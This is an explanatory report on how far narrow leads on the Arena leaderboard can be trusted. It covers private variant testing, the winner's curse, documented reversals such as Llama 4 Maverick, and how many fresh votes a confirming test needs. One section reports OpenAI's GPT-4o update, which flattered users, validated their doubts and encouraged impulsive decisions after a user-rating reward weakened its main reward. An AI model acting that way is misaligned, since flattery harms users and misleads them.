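Arena publishes the share of votes a filter removes more often than it publishes the filter's effect on scores, but the share gives a rough idea of that effect. If a filter removed a random tenth of the votes, a lead between two models with margins of ±5 would typically move by about 1 point. But filters don't remove votes at random. If the removed tenth were votes on repeated prompts, and the leader did 40 points better on those prompts than on the rest, removing them would erase a 4-point lead.

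Arena's reweighting of 23 July 2025 keeps the choice of pairings from biasing the scores, but it uses votes less efficiently, so the margins of error widened. A lead that was statistically clear on 22 July could therefore be a tie on 23 July with no loss of votes. Arena warned that leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images, would show more ties. On the same day, it also replaced its resampling method for computing the margins with a formula that gives nearly identical results.

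The votes added by the May 2026 change differ from the older ones in form as well as content. Arena discards a new battle if the visitor skips the vote, and in every remaining one the visitor chose a single answer. Ties pull win rates toward 50%, so the gaps between models should widen slightly as the share of votes without ties grows.

Arena also found that visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its effect and keep it out of the models' scores. The company bias matters most for narrow leads, because it would help whichever company's models visitors already chose to chat with. If the correction is slightly wrong, the remaining error affects all of that company's models together.

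### Votes from before and after release

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for models that a company had tested under a code name before release. The label means that the score may shift as prompts and votes change after launch.

Another problem with votes from before the release is that a company may test several versions and release the one with the best score. Because the votes are noisy, that score tends to overstate how good the model is (the winner's curse), so it is a poor basis for claiming a narrow lead. The released model may also differ from the one that visitors judged, as happened with Meta's Llama 4.

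Votes cast after the release did not affect the company's choice, so they could serve as a fresh evaluation if Arena scored them separately. When Arena announced the label, it mentioned waiting for new votes but not discarding the old ones. If the old votes still count, the score remains partly inflated. Suppose a model scores 1510 on 5,000 votes under its code name and 1504 once the total reaches 15,000. The formula above gives 1501 for the 10,000 votes cast after release, so the published score would still be 3 points too high, nearly as much as the 4-point lead that put Carbon in first place.

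Arena has discarded old votes in at least one case. On 12 July 2026 it rescored Fable 5 on four boards, covering code, images, documents and web search, using only votes from 1 July onward. It did not do this for the text board.

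## Documented reversals and their causes

Some models have dropped sharply on Arena after a strong start, and OpenAI once withdrew a model update that its own test users had liked. The developer or Arena later explained most of these reversals, but only some of the explanations are relevant to whether a lead of a few points would persist.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, in early April 2025. Its launch post, quoted on the blog thezvi, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a score that put that version in second place.

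Developers could not download the version that had earned the score. On 8 April, Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for the public to check, according to a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to tighten its rules and test the downloadable version. A Meta spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat, according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*.

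By 12 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder (2025), a German technology site. The site cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, but it put Maverick well behind the leaders.

The model in 32nd place was a different model from the experimental version, with a similar name, and the fall was large. The drop is therefore not evidence about chance, and it does not show that narrow leads tend to disappear. A repeat test would have collected new votes on the experimental version. The case does show how far tuning for the tastes of Arena's visitors can move a model's ranking, and that the name on the leaderboard may not identify the model a customer gets.

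### Many private variants, one public score

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried. To count them, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and looked for models under code names. They traced 27 to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for questions about images.

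They also suspected parallel testing because first place changed hands so quickly. Google's Gemini (Exp 1114) took it on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini took it back a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google probably had several versions ready. Each change came from a new entry, so none shows an old lead failing to persist.

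A company that tests several variants and releases the highest scorer gains in two ways. It picks a variant that is probably better than the rest, and it also picks one that was probably lucky. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the sampling error in each score has a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal curves, the winner's score exceeds the variants' average by

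c(N) × √(τ² + σ²)

Here c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.25 for fifty. The real fraction of the excess is τ²/(τ² + σ²), as in the shrinkage formula. The rest is the winner's curse, which new votes would not reproduce.

With 3,000 votes per variant, σ is about 6 points, judging by the margin on Gemini 4 Carbon's score. The table compares variants that are all equally good with variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure chosen for illustration:

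| Variants tested | Equal variants: gain from luck | Unequal variants: real gain | Unequal variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 13 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 12 points | 17 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 19 points | 7 points |

When 27 variants are equally good, luck raises the top scorer's result by more than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the top fifty of the 16 November leaderboard. If the variants differ in quality, less of the gain is luck and more of it should persist, at least among visitors like those who chose the winner.

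Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, generated battles for each, fitted Bradley–Terry scores and recorded the highest. They report the result inconsistently, saying in one place that ten variants add about 100 points and in another that twenty add about 50. By the formula above, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second about 27. Sampling error on 3,000 votes produces only 6, so nearly all of either gain would have to come from real differences between the variants and would persist on fresh votes from the same crowd.

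In another simulation, a company that tried several private variants overtook a company that entered only one, even though the second company's models were slightly better on average. A narrow lead may therefore partly reflect how many variants each company tried.

### Identical models with different scores

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the live Arena site under separate code names, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

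Cohere's two entries differed only in the battles they drew, so the 17-point gap between their scores is the cleanest measurement of chance among the documented cases. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the margin on the gap was about ±30. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart in roughly one test in four. If Cohere had published only the better score, it would have been about 8 points above the average of the two.

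They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Equally good versions would differ by 38 points only a few per cent of the time, so the gap was probably partly real. A company that picked the higher-scoring version would have gained from both a better model and luck, and it could not tell from one pair of scores how much came from each.

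Running private variants also gives a company Arena prompts that it can train on. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Arena's reply

Arena first replied on X that it designed its policy to stop companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", as quoted by Willison. It publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison objected that this left out the most interesting point. The rule prevents a company from attaching one variant's score to another, but the company can still look at all the scores before deciding which variant to release, and the public never sees the other scores.

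Arena argued in its longer response that the benefit is small. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would fade to zero as new votes arrived. This is close to the 14 points in the table above for 50 equal variants. According to The Decoder, Arena also disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage. That is hard to defend for the first published score, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average even when the variants are identical.

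How fast the advantage fades depends on how Arena treats the old votes. If it keeps the winner's 3,000 votes from private testing and adds new ones, the 11 points shrink as follows:

| New votes after release | Inflation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 points |
| 2,000 | 6.6 points |
| 7,000 | 3.3 points |
| 30,000 | 1 point |

In 2025 Arena proposed labeling a model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. On these figures, a model could lose the label while its score was still inflated by more than 4 points, the size of Carbon's lead.

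Arena also objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals for the identical models, and that the intervals overlapped. The current text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes them, and Arena is right that the scores differ by no more than chance allows. But this does not affect the experiment's main point, which is that a company can choose the luckier score.

Arena also said that the 8.8% figure for open models' share of the site wrongly excluded open-weight models, and put the share at 40.9%. The current text lists 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, 38.6% in total, so little disagreement remains.

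Arena also fairly objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants in their simulation, and that this choice determines the size of the gain. Companies keep the scores of rejected variants private, so outsiders cannot measure the actual spread, and the size of the advantage in practice remains in dispute. Arena adds that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. The formula supports the first claim, if "better" means better liked by Arena's visitors.

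The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Arena says any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere variants on the main board, all entered for their own experiments. Because they found no academic labs testing privately, they infer that only some developers knew about the option. Arena replies that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests the earlier version was unclear about this.

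Arena agrees that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, and Reka's in at most 3.3%. When a model appears more often, it collects votes faster, so its margin of error narrows sooner and early luck has less effect on its score.

Singh and colleagues kept their claims about private testing in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, and Cohere summarises the finding as some models having an unfair advantage. Arena has a growing commercial interest in the question. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (June 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

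### The present policy on testing before release

Arena's current policy explicitly allows companies to test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", but doesn't specify how many. Each variant gets its own code name and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then privately gives the company the result and removes the variant.

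Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of private variants too, and to limit how many a company can test, for instance to three at a time. Arena has done neither, so a company can still choose its best variant after seeing the scores.

The "preliminary" label is broader than the one Arena first proposed, because it applies no matter how many variants the company tested. Arena removes it after "enough fresh votes", but the policy gives no number, and readers can't tell how much a score still reflects early luck when the label is removed.

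Arena's rules also let a company list a model shortly before its public release if the company publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the listed and released models will be identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick on the board while offering developers a different model.

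The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a company choose the system prompt for a public model, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A company could have used the prompt to ask for the style that Arena's visitors like, and other users of the same model would not have seen that style. The current policy no longer mentions this option.

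### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

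The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people use the product. These users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

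One cause was a set of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

The case only partly resembles a preference win that failed on a wider test. OpenAI's account gives no win rates, so the users' preference may have been narrow or wide, and it describes no second side-by-side test after the release. OpenAI's explanations allow two readings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this reading, the preference wore off because praise that pleases a user once becomes tiresome after several days.

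The later account puts more weight on gaps in the tests. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and its user comparisons did not measure it in enough detail. Users might therefore have kept choosing flattering answers in side-by-side votes even while those answers harmed them. In that case, OpenAI would have been right to withdraw a model that was still winning those votes.

New votes from people who had used the model for a week would have reversed the original preference if it had worn off, but confirmed it if the tests had measured the wrong thing. New visitors would probably have confirmed it in either case, since they too would be meeting the flattery for the first time. Arena's votes usually come after one answer or a short conversation, so they cannot show whether a preference fades with use.

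### Scores that changed after release in 2026

The largest recent fall was that of OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2. On 21 April 2026, Arena (2026) announced that the model had taken first place on all of Arena's image boards. On the board for editing a single picture, it scored 1513, 125 points ahead of the next model. Two weeks later, Arena updated the model's scores and said the new ones reflected its full user base. In an August post, Arena put GPT Image 2 43 points ahead of a Microsoft model with 1420, which implies a score of 1463.

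The model had lost 50 points but was still first, because it had led by 125. A 20-point lead would not have survived that loss unless the rivals' scores had also fallen. Arena's wording suggests that the launch score came from only some of its visitors, and that the rest liked the model less. Later battles can also shift the scores of every model on a board, which may explain part of the drop.

The case of Claude Fable 5 is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Arena decided to rescore the model on four boards from votes cast since 1 July, but its log includes neither the old scores nor a reason for the decision. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, written while access to the model was suspended, offers a possible explanation. Fable 5 runs behind safety classifiers, programs that screen what it may do, and Anthropic can retune them at any time. Votes from June and July could therefore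 concern versions of the model with different restrictions. The cut-off date fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. On 4 August 2026, Arena replaced the scores of two versions of the image model Cosmos3 because it had switched from an outside host, fal.ai, to the model's own service. In 2025, it had listed copies of the image model Seedream 4 separately when different companies hosted them.

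Scoring changes moved models on Agent Arena as well as on the text board. Agent Arena is a board for AI systems that carry out tasks, and it uses signals from people's sessions alongside preference votes. One signal originally measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. Arena changed the formula on 12 October 2026 and reported that many models had shifted. Until 18 November, a model's score could also drop just because the field's average had changed. Arena now ties the scores to a fixed set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

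Gemini 4 Neon's 7-point lead over Muse Wonder on the text board disappeared within four days in November, the closest recent example on that board of a model losing a narrow lead soon after entry. Chance and a change of reasoning setting are possible causes.

### The cases sorted by cause

| Cause | Case | What changed | How well the evidence supports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 17 points between identical models | Very well, since only the battles differed |
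| Chance | Two versions of GPT-4 | Removing two votes changed first place | Well, since the models were almost exactly tied |
| Choosing the best variant | Private testing by Meta, Google and others | About 11 points after 50 tests, by Arena's estimate | By calculation only, since the rejected variants' scores are private |
| Changed model | Llama 4 Maverick | Second place to 32nd | Very well, since Arena and Meta both described the difference |
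| Changed model | Claude Fable 5 | Arena discarded the votes from June on four boards | Plausible, but Arena gave no reason |
| Changed rule | Claude Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | 22 points ahead without style control, 2 behind with it | Fairly well, though the two boards are some weeks apart |
| Preference that wore off | GPT-4o update | Withdrawn within days | Partly, since the tests may have measured the wrong thing |
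| Wider group of voters | GPT Image 2 | 1513 points to about 1463 | Fairly well, from Arena's brief explanation |

Score changes due to chance and to choosing the best variant are mostly under 20 points, the same range as narrow leads. Maverick and GPT Image 2 fell much further, and a margin of error accounts for neither drop. More votes would reduce the smaller changes, but would not have helped a developer who downloaded Maverick expecting the model that ranked second.

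The number of cases under each cause is a poor guide to how common the causes are. Arena, companies and journalists explain a reversal when it is large or embarrassing, or when somebody may have broken a rule. When neighbouring models trade places by a point or two in routine updates, few people look for a cause, so documented cases greatly underrepresent reversals due to chance. Huang and colleagues found the two decisive GPT-4 votes only because they searched for them.

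Similarly, leads that hold are missing from the documented cases because journalists and companies have little reason to write about a lead that lasts for months. In five of the seven narrow leads followed through Arena's later leaderboards, the same model stayed ahead.

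## How large a fresh test must be

The most direct way to check a narrow lead is to have new raters vote on new answers from the two models. With too few votes, a real lead will often fail to appear, and a tester may mistake that for evidence against it.

### The number of votes

Suppose model A wins a true share 0.5 + δ of its votes against model B, and ignore ties for now. Over n votes, A's observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% level declares a winner when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For an 80% chance of passing that line (80% power), A's true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Therefore

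δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

n = 2.80² / (4δ²) = 1.96/δ²

The constant 1.96 in the result matches the test's critical value only by coincidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the same formula but mostly uses 90% power, which raises the constant to 2.63.

| True lead in Arena points | Win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 59,000 | 79,000 |
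| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,200 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. At the pace of late November 2026, Arena's whole text board takes nearly five days to collect 59,000 votes. Each pair in Han and Kim's study of AI judges had at most 183 battles, far below any of these figures.

A tester who only wants to confirm that A leads can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer votes but can't show that B is ahead.

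### Ties, repeated prompts and common opponents

The effect of ties on the required number of votes depends on how the original board counted them. Suppose 24% of votes are ties, about the share for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. If a 5-point lead comes from a board without ties, the test needs 38,000 votes that pick a winner, or 50,000 in all. If it comes from Arena's standard board, which counts a tie as half a win for each model, ties have already reduced the lead, so the test needs only 38,000 × 0.76, or 29,000 votes in all.

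Closely related models tie more often. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 44% of battles between versions of one model ended in ties, compared with 35% of battles between unrelated models.

The table assumes a new prompt for every vote. With 20 votes on each prompt and the correlation of 0.04 used earlier, the number of votes needed rises from 9,500 to about 16,700. This matters for tests that reuse a fixed list of prompts, but hardly at all for Arena's own votes.

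Prompts that share a topic can cause the same problem even when none are repeated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models in its top ten were 6.6 percentage points apart, a gap that should take 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, and after allowing for that, detecting it would take 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

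An influence on every vote at once, such as an unusual month, is harder to deal with. If n₀ independent votes would be enough and any two votes have a correlation ρ, Lee shows that the test needs

n₀ × (1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

If ρ is only 0.0001, the number of votes needed rises from 9,500 to about 190,000. That correlation corresponds to the lead varying by about 3.5 Arena points between occasions. Several smaller tests in different months would therefore estimate the lasting lead better than one very large test.

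Choosing prompts carefully rarely helps. Lee proves that when a preference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the votes among them reliably beats following their natural mix. Carefully written questions can help, since win rates varied about a third less between prompts on MT-bench than on Arena, but a test that switches to them no longer measures the lead that Arena reported.

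Battles against common opponents also help estimate the gap between A and B, but each one is less informative than a direct battle. It measures only one model's score, and the estimated gap includes the errors in both scores. If the opponents' strengths are well known, A and B each need twice as many battles as a direct test would use, or 19,000 each for a 10-point lead.

This assumes the Bradley–Terry model is right. Bakshi and colleagues compared models' direct results with those implied by common opponents. The two agreed closely for unrelated models, but direct results between related models were more lopsided. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with Llama 3 8B, while results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, the gap in direct votes was about 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, so a 5-point gap on the leaderboard would be about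 7 points head to head. A direct test could then confirm it with 20,000 decisive votes instead of 38,000. A later Arena release gave a smaller multiplier, 1.24, with a wide margin of error, and counting ties as half wins lowered the original figure to 1.19.

### Planning for the shrunken lead

An observed lead is probably inflated, so using it in the formula makes the test too small. In the earlier example, a 4-point lead between two models with margins of ±5 shrank to an estimated 2.6 points. The formula gives 59,000 votes for a 4-point lead and 140,000 for a 2.6-point lead. With Carbon's actual margin of ±10, the estimate was 1.7 points, which requires more than 300,000 votes.

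Even 140,000 votes do not give an 80% chance of confirming the lead, because the true gap could be well above or below 2.6. Averaging over the possible gaps gives these results:

| Votes in the repeat | A significantly ahead | B significantly ahead | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,000 | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| 140,000 | 60% | 7% | 33% |

A tester who planned on the observed lead would expect to confirm it four times in five and would succeed about half the time.

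A lead that was barely statistically significant also needs a larger fresh test to confirm it. In Kotawala's example, Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The lead was barely significant by one method and not significant by another. Even if the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a test would need about twice as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

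Small pilots are a poor basis for choosing the size of a full test. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and gives an example in which one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full test of 731 votes. But a share based on 50 votes has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so two identical models could easily produce that result. For leading models, the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are a better guide to the likely lead.

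### Adding AI verdicts to a few human votes

AI verdicts are cheap, but they may be biased. Prediction-powered ranking uses a small set of human votes to measure the bias and subtract it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, describe the method, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. Have an AI judge decide a large number of comparisons, and calculate each model's average win rate from its verdicts.
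2. Take a smaller random set of comparisons, and collect both a human vote and the judge's verdict on each.
3. On that smaller set, subtract each model's human win rate from its win rate with the judge. The difference estimates the judge's bias.
4. Subtract the bias from the win rate in step 1.
5. Calculate how far apart two corrected win rates must be to rule out chance, and use the clear differences to give each model a range of possible ranks, much like Arena's rank spread.

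Here is an invented example with three models, in which a difference must exceed 3 percentage points to be clear:

| Model | Win rate with the judge | Estimated bias | Corrected win rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | +5 | 53% | 1–2 |
| B | 52% | −2 | 54% | 1–2 |
| C | 40% | −3 | 43% | 3 |

The judge put A well ahead of B. After the correction, B is slightly ahead, and the method reports that either could be first.

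Chatzi and colleagues tested this on 12 models with 6,336 comparisons, 990 of which included a human vote. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave 7 models, including the top two, a different most likely rank than human votes on all the comparisons did. With the correction, only 3 models had a different rank. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge did not improve on the 990 human votes alone.

The method gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, because a poor judge adds noise. In a close contest between two models, the best weight reduces the human votes needed by at most (2a − 1)², where a is how often the judge agrees with a human voter. A judge that agrees 70% of the time saves at most 16%, so a 10-point lead still takes at least about 8,000 human votes, however many verdicts the judge adds. At 80% agreement, it takes at least about 6,100.

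### Looking at the results while votes arrive

Testers often check the count as votes come in and stop when the lead looks clear. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a false winner. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times with methods designed for a single look at the 5% level. Between 30% and 51% of the runs produced at least one false statement.

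An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often people look. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current total on A before every vote:

new total = old total × (1 + λ) if A wins, or old total × (1 − λ) if B wins

A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of the current total on A before each vote. With λ at 0.03, the total is multiplied by 1.03 when A wins and by 0.97 when A loses, and a tie leaves it unchanged. After four wins and one loss, the gambler has 1.03⁴ × 0.97, or about 1.09 units. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare A better as soon as the total reaches 20. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process.

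The right stake depends on the size of the lead. If A truly leads by 10 points, a gambler who stakes 3% reaches 20 after about 7,200 votes on average. For an 80% chance of reaching 20, the tester must be willing to collect about 10,500 votes, compared with 7,500 for a one-sided test of fixed size. A gambler who stakes 10% tends to lose money even though A is better, because the losses outweigh such a small advantage. Khosravi and Huo average several gamblers with different stakes to avoid relying on one. Kotawala also spread the bets, and found that the sample had to be 2.15 times as large as in a fixed test.

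Khosravi and Huo's method covers tests in which every model answers the same questions, not pairwise battles. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SERPANT, a method for human votes that also directs new votes towards the models that are hardest to separate.

These tests can still fail if votes depend on one another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, 2026) adapted SERPANT to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. When they simulated results that were linked within blocks, such as the turns of one conversation, the adapted method reported too many false winners. Their own method treats each block as one piece of evidence. A tester collecting votes can similarly treat all votes from one conversation as a single bet.

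### A margin for calling two models equal

A test that finds no clear winner has not shown that the models are equal, since it may simply have been too small. To conclude that they are equal, the tester has to choose beforehand a lead too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. With 20,000 decisive votes, the interval is about ±5 Arena points. If the margin is 10 points, three results could look like this:

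| Observed lead | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −2 to 8 | Equal for practical purposes |
| 9 points | 4 to 14 | A is ahead, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 16 points | 11 to 21 | A is ahead by more than the margin |

If two models are exactly equal, it takes about 12,700 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 points of each other, and about 51,000 to show that they are within 5. Under LMArena's rule for ties, by contrast, a model with fewer votes ties with more rivals.

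A margin also makes superiority harder to show. A true lead of 10 points is only 5 points above a 5-point margin, so showing that it exceeds the margin takes about 38,000 votes instead of 9,500. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues found IBM's Granite 4.1 8B better than Microsoft's Phi-4 when any difference counted. With a margin of one percentage point, their method left the pair unresolved because Granite's lead was only 0.71 points.

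### A minimal protocol

Suppose a leaderboard shows A ahead of B by 15 points, and both margins are ±5. If typical gaps are about 5 points, the lead shrinks to an estimated 10. Before anyone sees a new vote, the tester should write down:

1. **The pair.** Name the exact model versions, reasoning settings, system prompts and hosts. Testing several pairs requires more votes for each. Kotawala calculates that keeping the overall error rate at 5% across 40 pairs takes 2.11 times as many.
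2. **The margin and the number of votes.** With a 10-point margin, 12,700 decisive votes give a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point lead, and an 80% chance of showing that the models are equal if they are.
3. **The prompts.** Draw new ones at random from the kind of use the claim is about, and use each once. Fix the mix of languages and tasks.
4. **The raters.** Say who they are and how ties count. Hide the models' names and randomise which answer appears on the left.
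5. **The stopping rule.** Either collect the planned number and look once, or use an anytime-valid test with a maximum number of votes. To allow for either winner, run one gambler for each model and require a total of 40 instead of 20.

The tester should then publish the result, whether or not it confirms the original win, with the vote counts and the interval. If testers publish only confirmations, the published wins will again tend to be overstated because of the winner's curse.

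### Whether a narrow lead is worth testing

For most people choosing a model, a 51% win rate probably doesn't matter. The better model wins, on average, two more comparisons than its rival in every hundred. Over a hundred comparisons, it comes out ahead only about 54% of the time and behind 38% of the time. People usually see one answer at a time, so they are even less likely to notice the difference. A noticeable difference in price or speed is likely to matter more.

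The gap between two models on one person's work can also differ from the average gap by more than a narrow lead. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 and lists pairs of models whose order may depend on the language of the prompt. Some of those reversals may be chance, because each pair has fewer than 600 votes on average, even before they are split by language. Someone who tries two models on a hundred of their own prompts has at least an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 64% or more. That test would miss a narrow lead but find a difference large enough to notice in daily use.

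Developers have a better reason to test narrow leads. If a service answers a million questions a day, a new model that wins 51% of comparisons with the old one would give the preferred answer about 20,000 more times a day than the old one would. Ten real improvements of 5 rating points each also add up to a 50-point lead, or a 57% win rate. But a developer who keeps every change that looks 5 points better in a small test will keep many that don't help.
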